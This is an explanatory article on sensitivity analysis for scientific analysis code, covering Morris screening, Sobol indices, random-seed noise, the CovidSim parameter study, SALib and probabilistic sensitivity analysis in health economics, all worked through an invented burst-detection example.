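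Parameters can also belong together because they share a source or a purpose. PBAC's guidance allows applicants to vary natural groups of inputs together, such as the costs of all the clinical outcomes in a model. In burst detection, a higher threshold can split one burst into several, so a laboratory that uses the 90th percentile might also choose a wider merge gap to rejoin the pieces. The table shows how much this link could matter in the invented example, with the window fixed at 100 milliseconds.

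| Permitted changes to threshold and merge gap | Values of Y | Conclusion fails in |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination | 2, 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 of 4 |
| Both change or neither does | 2, −1 | 1 of 2 |
| At most one changes | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 of 3 |

The program's output can't show which of these rows is the right one.

Some combinations of analysis choices make no sense, such as removing all left-handed participants and then adjusting for handedness (Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues, 2025, *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*). Others fail only in certain data. For example, a strict rule for removing outliers and a complex statistical model may each be reasonable, yet give unstable results together in a small sample (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026, *Multicurious*). *Multicurious* recommends judging each combination as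 a whole, in every order the steps could run, and publishing the rejected combinations with reasons.

### What makes an alternative defensible?

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes that researchers report the results of all reasonable specifications, meaning those that are sensible tests of the theory, statistically valid, and not redundant. It treats log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) as redundant, and time windows of 100 and 101 milliseconds would be too. Near-duplicates rarely add information, but they inflate the count of whichever result they repeat.

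Simonsohn and colleagues applied these criteria to a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They identified five main decisions, including which storms to leave out and how to score the femininity of a name, which produced 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 specifications gave significant support to the claim.

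Critics of the original study had disputed which analyses were valid. Simonsohn and colleagues could largely avoid that dispute because, even with the original storms and the original treatment of property damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant. But they accept that competent researchers will often disagree about what is reasonable, and their criteria don't resolve those disagreements.

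Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that many analyses treat options as interchangeable when some are clearly worse or answer a different question. If an analysis has five choices with two options each, and only one option in each pair is justified, then one of the 32 specifications is sound. Averaging all 32 gives very little information about the effect.

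Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three ways in which options can fail to be equivalent:

- They may measure the thing of interest with different accuracy. A single question from a 25-item questionnaire, for example, is much less reliable than the whole questionnaire.
- They may estimate different effects. In the burst script, a separate cut-off for each person and a common cut-off for everyone arguably answer different questions.
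- They may differ in precision. A much stricter noise limit could leave so few people that the difference between the groups was mostly chance.

They simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation directly raised depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. They then combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of variables to adjust for, and four rules for outliers, which made 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. A tool that used these specifications would have cast doubt on a true conclusion.

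Much of the trouble came from adjusting for fatigue. In the simulated data, inflammation and depression both caused fatigue, and adjusting for a shared effect of two variables distorts the estimated link between them. Specifications that adjusted for fatigue tended to give negative estimates.

For each choice, Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept all the options that were practically equivalent and dropped any that were clearly worse. This left two ways of combining the markers and three outlier rules, or six specifications. Fatigue was harder, because a researcher with only these data could not tell whether it was a cause or a result of depression. They therefore ran the six specifications twice, with and without adjustment for fatigue, and kept the two sets separate. A tool could do the same and report that the conclusion depends on the role of fatigue, which is more useful than a percentage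 across both sets.

### Who decides what is equivalent?

Rohrer and colleagues agree that mixing different research questions exaggerates uncertainty. But they doubt that sorting alternatives by equivalence works well in practice, since it depends on knowledge that researchers often lack, especially about what causes what. Unclear cases may be common, and each one splits the analysis again. Researchers could also dismiss alternatives as non-equivalent because they dislike the results. Rohrer and colleagues cite two groups who applied the same method to the same three datasets on teenagers' wellbeing and digital technology use. One found only small associations, and the other found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

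Short and colleagues suggest treating defensibility and equivalence as separate tests. An option is defensible if it could pass peer review on its own, and options are equivalent if they are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. For example, researchers commonly filter brain recordings to keep frequencies from 0.1 to 30 hertz or from 1 to 30 hertz. Both filters are defensible, but the second weakens slow waves, so they are not equivalent in a study of slow waves. They would keep all the defensible options when the aim is to find out why published studies disagree, and only the equivalent ones when the aim is to test a particular effect.

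A sensitivity analysis tool probably needs both tests. It could flag a parameter when an equivalent alternative overturns the conclusion, and separately list defensible alternatives that change the question. Short and colleagues also allow researchers to test equivalence on the data, by checking whether the options give similar results on a chosen measure. As with the expert's check, that measure must not be Y, or the tool would discard every alternative that changed the conclusion.

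Heyman and colleagues tried to avoid leaving the choice of alternatives to a single researcher. They were studying whether words that speed up the recognition of related words in English, as "cat" does for "dog", do the same in German. They collected data-processing options from 34 published papers and 64 usable survey responses by researchers. Each source supplied options that the other lacked. For example, the option to drop reaction times under 50 milliseconds came only from the survey, and the option to drop those over 2,500 milliseconds came only from the papers.

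Together these gave 18 decisions and about 1.7 billion combinations. In a second survey, 56 researchers rated each option as appropriate or not. Heyman and colleagues kept the options that a majority rated appropriate, which left 11,520 combinations, and ran them all in two orders. The correlation between the languages ranged from 0.27 to 0.31.

Even experts can put together combinations of options that don't quite make sense. When the raters chose their own preferred option for each decision and put the steps in order, three of the resulting analyses did not end by calculating the correlation, and Heyman and colleagues dropped them. Of the other 53, 20 contained a minor inconsistency or ambiguity, such as removing the made-up words before a step that needed them. The program would still run, but the later step would do nothing.

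The correlations in these 53 analyses ranged more widely, from 0.20 to 0.33. One reason seems to be that some analyses used a test to remove participants whose response times formed more than one cluster, and these tended to give lower correlations. Most raters had not endorsed the test, so the 11,520 combinations did not include it. The conclusion still held, perhaps because the dataset was very large, with 8,808 participants. In a smaller study, a majority vote could remove the one option that overturns the result. A tool that uses such ratings should still run the minority options and show how many experts supported each.

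The raters judged whether options were appropriate, not whether they were equivalent, so the survey only partly addresses Del Giudice and Gangestad's concern. It was also slow, and the whole project took about 15 months. AI reviewers would be faster, but the one used on the football analyses judged each analysis as a whole, and Balaji and colleagues argue that reviewers also need to judge individual options. Human ratings could take less work per study if a field reused them. For example, many studies of word recognition involve the same decisions about slow responses and careless participants.

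## How do repeated runs show which parameters matter?

Even with a list of parameters and some defensible alternatives for each, a tool can rarely run every specification, because 20 parameters with two values each already give more than a million. The methods in this section run far fewer and use the results to estimate how strongly each parameter influences Y.

### One-at-a-time analysis

A one-at-a-time analysis that tries one alternative value for each of d parameters takes d + 1 runs. For the burst-counting script it takes four, and Y stays positive in all of them, so the tool would not flag the failure that appears when the threshold and the merge gap change together.

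A more careful tool could have predicted that failure from the same four runs by adding up the two separate changes: 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. But the sum is right only because these effects do not interact. Suppose instead that widening the merge gap matters only when a high threshold has already broken the bursts into pieces, and that raising the threshold matters only when the gap is wide:

Y = 2 + 6W − 3TG.

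Now Y stays at 2 when either T or G changes alone, and falls to −1 when both change. A one-at-a-time analysis would miss the influence of both parameters, because none of its four runs changes T and G together.

When parameters are changed one at a time, the tool can immediately flag any parameter for which a single defensible change overturns the conclusion, and the researcher can easily see why. If no single change overturns it, the conclusion may still not be robust, because this method doesn't test combinations of changes.

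Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017, drawn from 19 fields. Of the sensitivity analyses whose method they could identify, 42% changed one input at a time. In medicine, researchers often varied all the inputs together to show how uncertain the result was, then changed them one at a time to rank them. Simple scatterplots of the runs they already had would have given a ranking.

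One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model, in which a parameter has the same effect whatever the values of the other parameters. But 57 (20%) of the 280 highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed used it on a model that was clearly not linear. Their higher figure of 65% includes another 125 papers in which either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear. The 20% figure is safer, though typical practice may be worse than in these papers.

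They also use geometry to explain the weakness of changing one parameter at a time. If every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, with the baseline in the middle, the possible combinations of three parameters fill a cube. Changing one parameter at a time from the baseline reaches at most the centres of the cube's faces, so every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but the equivalent share is 0.25% with ten parameters and about 0.0000025% with 20.

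These percentages are a little unfair to one-at-a-time analysis, since no practical number of runs could fill a ten-dimensional space. More importantly, a random sample includes runs in which many parameters differ from the baseline, while a one-at-a-time analysis never changes more than one parameter per run.

### Morris screening

Morris screening also changes one parameter per run, but it does so from many different starting points. Max Morris introduced it in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. It works as follows:

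1. Scale each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and divide the range into p evenly spaced levels.
2. Pick a random starting specification and run the program.
3. Change one parameter by a step Δ and run the program again. Keep the new value instead of going back.
4. Change the remaining parameters in the same way, in random order, until each has changed once. This path is called a trajectory. It takes d + 1 runs.
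5. Repeat from r random starting points, which takes r(d + 1) runs in total.

Each step gives one elementary effect, the change in Y divided by the size of the step:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, ..., xᵢ + Δ, ..., x_d) − f(x₁, ..., x_d)] / Δ.

The step is large, usually just over half of the parameter's range, and r is usually between 5 and 15. With only two values per parameter, as in the burst example, the step is the whole range. One possible trajectory through the example is:

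| Step | W | T | G | Y | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Change G | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | G: −1.5 |
| Change W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | W: +6 |
| Change T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 | T: −1.5 |

The last step lowers T from 1 to 0 and raises Y by 1.5, so the effect of T is 1.5 / (−1) = −1.5.

After r trajectories, each parameter has r elementary effects, which the method reduces to two scores. The mean absolute effect, μ*, measures the parameter's overall influence. It uses absolute values so that effects don't cancel out when a parameter raises Y in some places and lowers it in others. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the effect varies from place to place. A large σ means that the parameter interacts with others or that its own effect is nonlinear, but σ alone doesn't show which.

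In the original burst formula, μ* is 6 for the window and 1.5 for each of the other parameters, and σ is 0 for all of them. In the version with the interaction, the effect of T is 0 when G is 0 and −3 when G is 1. Over many trajectories, μ* and σ for T would both be near 1.5, so Morris screening would detect the parameter that one-at-a-time analysis missed.

The trajectory in the table also happened to include the specification that overturns the conclusion, and it used only as many runs as the one-at-a-time analysis, four. Each trajectory visits four of the eight specifications, so it has a 50% chance of including the failing one, and ten trajectories would all miss it only about once in a thousand tries. The scores alone would not show the failure, so a tool should also check whether Y > 0 in every run.

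Teodoro, Kurc and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Methods and Parallel Execution for Algorithm Sensitivity Analysis with Parameter Tuning*, applied the method to a program that outlines cell nuclei in microscope images of brain tumours. The program had 15 parameters, mostly thresholds and size limits, with 21 trillion possible combinations. They measured how many pixels changed from the result with the default settings, using up to 15 trajectories, or 240 runs. The scores shifted as they added trajectories, but the split between important and unimportant parameters hardly changed. They dropped seven parameters and kept eight for closer study, including some with only medium influence, because large values of σ made them cautious about dropping more.

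Dropping weak parameters is riskier when the aim is to test a conclusion. In the burst example, the threshold and the merge gap each have a quarter of the window's influence, so a tool that kept only the strongest parameter would discard the pair that matters. A better method is to compare effects with the distance between the baseline Y and the point where the conclusion fails. That distance is 2 here, so an effect of 1.5 is large. A tool should drop parameters only if the sum of their effects would be small compared with that distance.

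### Sobol indices

To compute Sobol indices, which divide the variance of Y among the parameters, the analyst gives every parameter a probability distribution, usually one that makes all values in its range equally likely, and considers what would happen if all the parameters took random values. Y would then vary, with some variance V(Y). If the parameters are independent of each other, this variance splits exactly into parts:

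V(Y) = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + ... + V₁₂...d.

Here Vᵢ is the part due to parameter i alone, Vᵢⱼ is the extra part due to the interaction between i and j, and the later terms cover interactions among three or more parameters. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / V(Y) = V[E(Y | xᵢ)] / V(Y).

The inner part of the formula is the average of Y over all the other parameters, with xᵢ held at one value. The outer part measures how much that average varies as xᵢ changes. The index is also the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ were fixed.

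The total-effect index adds every interaction in which the parameter takes part:

STᵢ = E[V(Y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(Y),

where x₋ᵢ means all the parameters except xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody settled everything except xᵢ. A gap between the two indices is a sign of interactions.

In the burst example, suppose each parameter is equally likely to take either value. With W at 0, Y averages 0.5 over the other parameters, and with W at 1 it averages 6.5. The variance of two equally likely values is the square of half their difference, so V_W = 3² = 9. The averages for the threshold are 4.25 and 2.75, which gives a variance of 0.75² = 0.5625, and the merge gap gives the same. The three variances total 10.125. The table shows the resulting indices and those for the version with the interaction.

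| Parameter | Original: first-order | Original: total-effect | Interaction: first-order | Interaction: total-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (window) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| T (threshold) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| G (merge gap) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.105 |

In the original version, the first-order indices add up to 1 because no parameters interact. In the other version they add up to 0.947, and the total-effect indices of T and G are twice their first-order indices. In both versions the window accounts for most of the variance, even though changing it only strengthens the conclusion. A tool can avoid this by computing the indices on the conclusion itself, scored 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, as the next section explains.

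The decomposition also assumes that the parameters are independent. If laboratories always change the threshold and the merge gap together, the first-order indices are 0.8 for the window and 0.2 each for the threshold and the merge gap, which add up to 1.2. The total-effect index of the threshold is 0, because fixing the merge gap also fixes the threshold. Neither set of indices divides the variance sensibly. The simplest remedy is to treat linked parameters as one, which gives the pair an index of 0.2.

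### Estimating the indices from runs

The burst example has only eight specifications, so the averages are easy to calculate exactly. For a real program, the usual approach is to estimate them from two tables of random specifications:

1. Draw N random specifications and write them as a table A, with a row for each specification and a column for each parameter.
2. Draw another N in the same way, as a table B.
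3. For each parameter i, copy A but take column i from B. Call this table ABᵢ.
4. Run the program on every row of every table. A and B need N runs each, and the d mixed tables need N runs each, so the total is N(d + 2).

Row j of A and row j of ABᵢ differ only in parameter i, so any difference in Y between them is due to that parameter. The total-effect index is half the average squared difference, divided by the variance:

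STᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σⱼ [f(A)ⱼ − f(ABᵢ)ⱼ]² / V(Y).

The factor of one half is needed because the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution averages twice the variance. In the burst example, resampling the threshold changes its value half the time, which moves Y by 1.5. The average squared difference is therefore 1.125, and half of it is 0.5625, as before. The method resembles Morris screening because each pair of rows changes one parameter from a random starting point.

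The first-order index uses the opposite comparison. Row j of B and row j of ABᵢ share only parameter i, so the more their outputs agree, the more that parameter matters by itself:

Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σⱼ f(B)ⱼ [f(ABᵢ)ⱼ − f(A)ⱼ] / V(Y).

The R package *sensobol* (2021) uses these two formulas by default. Some designs use more than two basic tables, but Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2020) that the two-table design estimated total effects better.

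Teodoro and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the eight parameters left after their screening. With N at 200, it required 2,000 runs, which took 42 hours on 128 computing nodes. The first-order indices added up to 0.74, so about a quarter of the variance came from interactions. Ranking the parameters by first-order index would have understated the importance of the setting that controls whether a pixel's neighbours are the four beside it or all eight around it. Its first-order index was 0.02, fourth of the eight, but its total-effect index was 0.21, second only to a threshold for picking out candidate nuclei.

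The estimates are noisy when N is small. With N = 50, Teodoro and colleagues estimated a first-order index of 0.89 and a total effect of 0.77 for the main threshold in a second program. The true total effect includes the first-order index, so it can't be lower. With N = 200, the estimates were 0.93 and 0.96.

### What the methods cost

The table compares the number of runs for a program with 20 parameters. The last column assumes each run takes ten seconds and the runs go one after another.

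| Method | Formula | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time, one alternative each | d + 1 | 21 | 3.5 minutes |
| Morris screening, r = 10 | r(d + 1) | 210 | 35 minutes |
| Sobol indices, N = 1,024 | N(d + 2) | 22,528 | 2.6 days |
| Every combination of two values | 2^d | 1,048,576 | 121 days |

Morris screening takes only half an hour longer than one-at-a-time analysis, and the extra time is worthwhile because it can reveal the effects of parameter combinations, which one-at-a-time analysis misses. Sobol indices need about 100 times as much computing as Morris screening, so it makes sense to use them only on parameters that survive a first screening, unless the program is very fast. The saving depends on how many parameters drop out. Teodoro and colleagues used 240 screening runs and 2,000 further runs instead of the 3,400 that all 15 parameters would have needed. The runs are independent,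 so many processors can do them in parallel, and an emulator, a fast statistical model that stands in for the program, can reduce their number further.

### Separating parameter effects from random noise

A program that draws random numbers can give a different Y for every seed, and a tool that doesn't account for this may attribute noise to a parameter. The burst script, for example, picks 30 volunteers at random with seed 7. Suppose that changing only the seed moves Y with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the baseline run and the run with the higher threshold use different seeds, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.1 (0.8 × √2) from chance alone. The real effect of the threshold is 1.5, so a single comparison could easily show no effect or one twice as large.

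The tool should therefore begin by rerunning the baseline with perhaps 20 seeds, which measures the noise and tests the conclusion. At the baseline, Y is 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so it would rarely be negative. With the higher threshold, Y averages only 0.5, and if the noise follows a bell curve, about one seed in four would give a negative result. Whether a single run flagged the threshold would then depend on the seed, so it would be better to report the share of seeds for which the conclusion fails.

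A common way to reduce the noise in a comparison is to average each specification over several seeds. With 16 seeds, the noise falls from 1.1 to about 0.3. Another common way, which takes fewer runs, is to use the same seed before and after each change. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) calls this common random numbers. With the same seed, the script picks the same 30 volunteers for both thresholds, so much of the noise cancels.

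But reusing the seed can fail without warning. If the tool changes the noise limit and one more volunteer is excluded, the same seed may pick quite different people from the shorter list. The comparison would then be as noisy as one with different seeds. A safer design would give each volunteer a fixed random number and always pick the 30 remaining volunteers with the lowest numbers.

A tool can also treat the seed as one more parameter and compute its Sobol index. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 adds 0.64 to the variance, so the seed's share is 6%, slightly more than the threshold's 5%. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity for Discrete Fracture Network* (2023) points out that seeds have no meaningful notion of distance, so seed 8 is no closer to seed 7 than seed 9,000 is. The tool can swap one seed for another, but the size of a Morris step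 has no meaning for a seed.

The order of averaging also matters. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) distinguishes averaging Y over the noise before computing the indices from computing a separate set of indices for each random realisation. The first approach shows which parameters change the typical result. The second gives a spread of values for each index and seems closer to the situation of a researcher who published the result of a single run with one seed.

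Some parameters change the amount of noise but not the average. If the script sampled 10 volunteers instead of 30, Y would be about the same on average but would vary much more between runs. Averaging over seeds would hide this effect, even though the conclusion would fail more often. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, describes running a separate sensitivity analysis on the variance of the noise, which would detect this effect.

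Teodoro and colleagues used a simpler method for a program with a random clustering step. They added a dummy parameter that the program never received, so any apparent effect it had was noise. With five trajectories, the weakest real parameter scored slightly below the dummy. With 15, the weakest scored about six times as high as the dummy, and the most influential about 580 times as high. A dummy adds one run per trajectory and provides a noise level to compare every other parameter with.

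### CovidSim: from 940 parameters to 19

These methods become harder to apply when a program has hundreds of parameters. CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, models an epidemic person by person, and its results influenced the British government's move towards suppressing Covid-19 in March 2020. Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań counted 940 parameters in its input files for a sensitivity analysis published in 2021.

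The researchers narrowed down the parameters mostly without sensitivity analysis. Many, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the Covid-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers selected 60 to vary in exploratory rounds, grouped by whether they described the disease, the interventions or the places where people meet. They gave each parameter a range based on data or expert opinion, with all values equally likely.

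The adaptive sampling method started with very few values for each parameter and added more only where the extra runs changed the results. The final analysis included the 19 parameters that the method refined at least once in the exploratory rounds. It took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, far fewer than the 21,504 that the two-table design would need with N at 1,024.

Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The first-order indices of all 19 parameters summed to a little under 80% of the variance in the first scenario and about 90% in the second, and interactions between parameters accounted for the rest.

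The result supports the common hope that a few parameters cause most of the variation in a model's output, but less strongly than the fall from 940 parameters to 19 suggests. Experts had removed about 880 parameters before the exploratory runs, so the runs could not have detected an influential one among them. The analysis also could not make up for flaws in the model or the scenarios. Even with all 19 parameters varying, the predicted range did not match the deaths that the UK later recorded.

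The study also measured how much the parameters changed the predicted number of deaths, not whether they changed the policy conclusion. In the first scenario, the average prediction was almost twice the original 8,700 deaths, and the worst cases were five or six times as high. But the main message of the original report was that the country would need to combine several interventions, and the researchers acknowledged that its authors had not claimed to predict the death count. To test that message, a tool would have to vary the parameters and compare different sets of interventions in each run.

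### What SALib does and what the user supplies

Nobody has to program these methods from scratch. SALib, an open-source Python library, draws the samples for Morris screening, Sobol indices and several other methods, and computes the scores from the results. The user has to define the problem and run the program. For the burst script, the code could look like this:

```python
from SALib.sample import sobol as sampler
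from SALib.analyze import sobol as analyser

problem = {
    "num_vars": 3,
    "names": ["window", "percentile", "gap"],
    "bounds": [[50, 100], [75, 90], [20, 50]],
}
specs = sampler.sample(problem, 1024, calc_second_order=False)
Y = np.array([run_script(w, p, g) for w, p, g in specs])
result = analyser.analyze(problem, Y, calc_second_order=False)
```

SALib does most of the mathematics in three short steps, but most of the work is in `run_script`, which the user has to write. It must put the percentile into `config.json`, pass the other two values to the function, run the analysis and return Y. It must also round the window and the gap to whole numbers of readings, because SALib draws values such as 73.4. If a run crashes, the user has to decide what to do about the missing Y. The user also chooses the names and bounds in `problem`, and SALib cannot check whether they are complete or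 defensible.

The example in apsimNGpy's *Sensitivity analysis workflow Part 2 (SALib driven workflow)* shows how easily a user can trust the output too much. apsimNGpy connects SALib to APSIM, a crop simulator, and the example varies planting density and nitrogen fertiliser with a base sample size N of 16. By default, SALib also estimates the interaction of every pair of parameters, which raises the number of runs for d parameters from N(d + 2) to N(2d + 2), here 96. For maize yield, the total-effect index was 0.92 ± 0.49 for nitrogen and 0.45 ± 0.45 for planting density.

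Intervals that wide barely support even the ranking, although Morris screening and another method also put nitrogen first. A second Sobol run gave the interaction a negative index and nitrogen a total effect of 1.09, which is impossible because a share of the variance can't exceed 1. According to the documentation, negative indices usually mean too few samples. An automated tool could check for negative indices and total effects above 1, and add runs until the intervals are narrow enough to separate the parameters.

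### Do the methods agree?

*Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods, including Morris screening, Sobol indices and several kinds of regression, on three environmental simulators: a river-flow model with 6 parameters, a water-quality model with 13 and a crop model with 12. Most methods used 10,000 runs of each simulator.

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 when they have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical. It was 0.80 for the river model, 0.89 for the water-quality model and 0.83 for the crop model. Agreement was probably easier to reach because one or two parameters dominated each simulator. Programs whose parameters have similar influence would be a harder test.

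The methods agreed less on how much each parameter mattered. In the crop model they all ranked the same parameter first, but its share of the total influence was 28% with Morris screening and 63% with Sobol indices. Some of this gap arises because Sobol indices square each effect, which increases the share of the large ones. In the burst example, the window similarly accounts for 6 out of 9, or 67%, of the effects but 89% of the variance. A rule such as "ignore any parameter below 10%" would therefore drop different parameters depending on the method.

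Linear regression was the least reliable method for judging how strongly a parameter affects the output. For the water-quality model, it gave two parameters equal weight, although the total-effect index of one was almost four times that of the other. Newman and colleagues found Sobol indices the easiest to interpret. They found regression trees, which split the runs into groups by parameter values, useful for seeing which parameters interact. They also warn that Sobol indices can mislead when the output is highly skewed, because a few extreme runs then account for much of the variance.

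The parameter rankings depended on the number of runs as well as the method. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 runs changed some of the rankings for the two larger simulators, so a tool that stops early should repeat its ranking with fresh samples before anyone relies on it.

The parameter ranking also depended on the choice of output. In the water-quality model, it changed with the day of the year, because groundwater matters more in a dry summer and other processes dominate when it rains. A researcher making a claim about summer pollution would learn little from a ranking based on the annual average, even if every method produced the same ranking.

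## How does probabilistic sensitivity analysis show that a conclusion is at risk?

A ranking of parameters by influence leaves out the number that a researcher with a claim to defend most needs, which is the chance that the claim fails when all the uncertain parameters vary together. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis estimates that chance as follows:

1. Give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution over its defensible values. The distributions come from the same sources as the ranges.
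2. Draw a value for every parameter at random, which gives one specification.
3. Run the program and record whether the conclusion holds. For the burst script, that means checking whether Y > 0.
4. Repeat many times and report the share of runs in which the conclusion held.

The standard error of this share is

√(p(1 − p) / N),

where p is the true share and N is the number of runs. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. With 1,000 runs and a true share of 90%, the error is about one percentage point whether the program has three parameters or 300. At ten seconds a run, that takes just under three hours, compared with 2.6 days for the Sobol indices of a program with 20 parameters.

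Rare failures are harder to find. If the conclusion fails with a probability of one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will include no failure. After N runs without a failure, a tool can report only that the probability of failure is very likely below 3/N, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs.

Structural engineers make the same calculation when they estimate the probability that a load will exceed what a beam can bear. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that set up such a calculation from a plain-language description. The agents list the uncertain quantities and their distributions, write down the limit and choose a method, and the engineer confirms or corrects the main decisions. Only ordinary solver code produces the failure probability, because a language model might invent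 a plausible one. A tool for scientific code needs the same rule. A language model can propose the distributions, but the share of runs that change the conclusion has to come from actual runs.

### The chance of failure in the burst example

The burst script's output was Y = 2 + 6W − 1.5T − 1.5G. The conclusion fails in only one of the eight specifications, the one that combines the 100-millisecond window (W = 0), the 90th percentile (T = 1) and the 50-millisecond merge gap (G = 1).

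If both values of each parameter are equally likely, the chance of that specification is ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%. But equal probabilities are also an assumption, and a slightly odd one if the researcher had reasons for the current settings. If an expert instead gives the alternatives for W, T and G probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the chance of failure falls to 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.8%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the parameters are independent. If laboratories always change the threshold and the merge gap together, the chance of failure is 0.7 × 0.2.

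| Assumption about the parameters | Chance that the conclusion fails |
|---|---|
| Both values equally likely, independent | 12.5% |
| Alternatives at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, independent | 2.8% |
| The same, but T and G always change together | 14% |

The link between two parameters raises the risk fivefold, even though each parameter's own probability stays the same. A tool that draws each parameter separately, the easiest method to program, would miss this increase.

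A 2.8% chance of failure does not mean a 97.2% chance that patients really have more bursts. All the runs use the same data, so the figure doesn't account for how the answer might change with another sample of patients. It also leaves out any fault that all eight specifications share.

### Is the treatment worth its price?

In *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using Monte Carlo simulation*, Doubilet, Begg and Weinstein (1985) applied the method to medical decision trees, which compare treatments by the probability and value of each outcome. They repeatedly drew every probability and value at random from its distribution and recorded how often each treatment came out best.

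Health economists now use the same approach to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. They measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is one year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as less than one. If the health service will pay up to λ for a QALY, the net benefit of a new treatment over the old one is

Y = λ × (extra QALYs) − (extra cost),

and the treatment is cost-effective if Y > 0.

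*A model based cost-utility analysis of Embedding referral to structured self-management education* (Pollard, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Embedding, a package of measures meant to get more people with type 2 diabetes in England onto courses that teach them to manage the disease. The effects on blood sugar, weight, blood pressure and cholesterol came from a trial in 64 general practices, and a simulation used them to project each patient's complications and costs over a lifetime.

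The package itself cost 52 pence per patient, but over a lifetime it added £48.19 in costs and 0.0058 QALYs, or £8,311 per QALY. At the limit of £20,000 per QALY that Pollard and colleagues used, the net benefit was about £68 per person. They then drew 2,000 sets of parameter values and simulated 5,000 patients with each. The package was cost-effective in 73.1% of the draws.

Pollard and colleagues also ran 18 alternative analyses to cover uncertainties that the parameters' distributions did not include. Three of them overturned the result.

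| Evidence or assumption about the package's effect | Extra QALYs | Probability of being cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.0058 | 73.1% |
| Effect lasts ten years | 0.0156 | 89.8% |
| Blood-sugar effect from providers of Spotlight courses | 0.0021 | 48.2% |
| Blood-sugar effect from providers of Diabetes 2gether or 4ward courses | −0.0009 | 30.6% |
| Attendance at 12 months, with course benefits from earlier studies | −0.0030 | 10.9% |

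The paper's text gives 14.4% for the last of these, but the difference doesn't affect the point. The 73.1% describes the uncertainty within one reading of the evidence, and changing the evidence moved the probability much further than that uncertainty would suggest. Pollard and colleagues did not recommend the package for general use, and wanted a new trial, ideally randomised, of anything similar. A tool should avoid combining the results from different analysis choices into one percentage. It could run the draws separately for each set of choices and show the results side by side.

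The probability also depends on the limit chosen for the test. In *Cost-effectiveness of perioperative durvalumab plus FLOT*, an American evaluation of a drug combination for stomach cancer, the probability of being cost-effective was 77.1% at a limit of $150,000 per QALY and 18.85% at $100,000. Health economists therefore often plot the probability against a range of limits, in a graph called an acceptability curve.

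A tool could draw the same curve for any scientific claim. With the expert's probabilities, the burst conclusion holds 97.2% of the time if any difference above zero counts. If the difference must exceed one burst per minute to matter to patients, the conclusion holds only 74.8% of the time, because three of the eight specifications fail at that threshold.

### Influence on the output and influence on the conclusion

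When both values of each parameter are equally likely, the window accounts for 89% of the variance of Y. To find out which parameters put the conclusion at risk, a tool can replace Y with a variable F, which is 1 when the conclusion fails and 0 when it holds, and compute the Sobol indices of F. Raguet and Marrel (2018) call this target sensitivity analysis in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*. The variance of such a variable is p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of failure (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026). Here p is 1/8, so the variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64.

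For the window, the calculation goes as follows:

- The chance of failure is 1/4 if the window is 100 milliseconds and 0 if it is 50. The variance of these two equally likely values is (1/8)² = 1/64, so the first-order index is 1/7.
- If the threshold and the merge gap are already known, the window affects F only when both have their alternative values, which happens a quarter of the time. F is then 0 or 1 with equal chances, and has a variance of 1/4. The average remaining variance is 1/16, or 4/64, so the total-effect index is 4/7.

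The threshold and the merge gap have exactly the same indices because the failure occurs only when all three parameters take particular values. The first-order indices add up to only 3/7, so interactions account for the other 4/7 of the variance of F, although the formula for Y contains no interactions. They arise because F jumps from 0 to 1 when Y crosses a limit, and Y crosses it only through the combined effect of the parameters.

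With the expert's probabilities, the window drops to last place.

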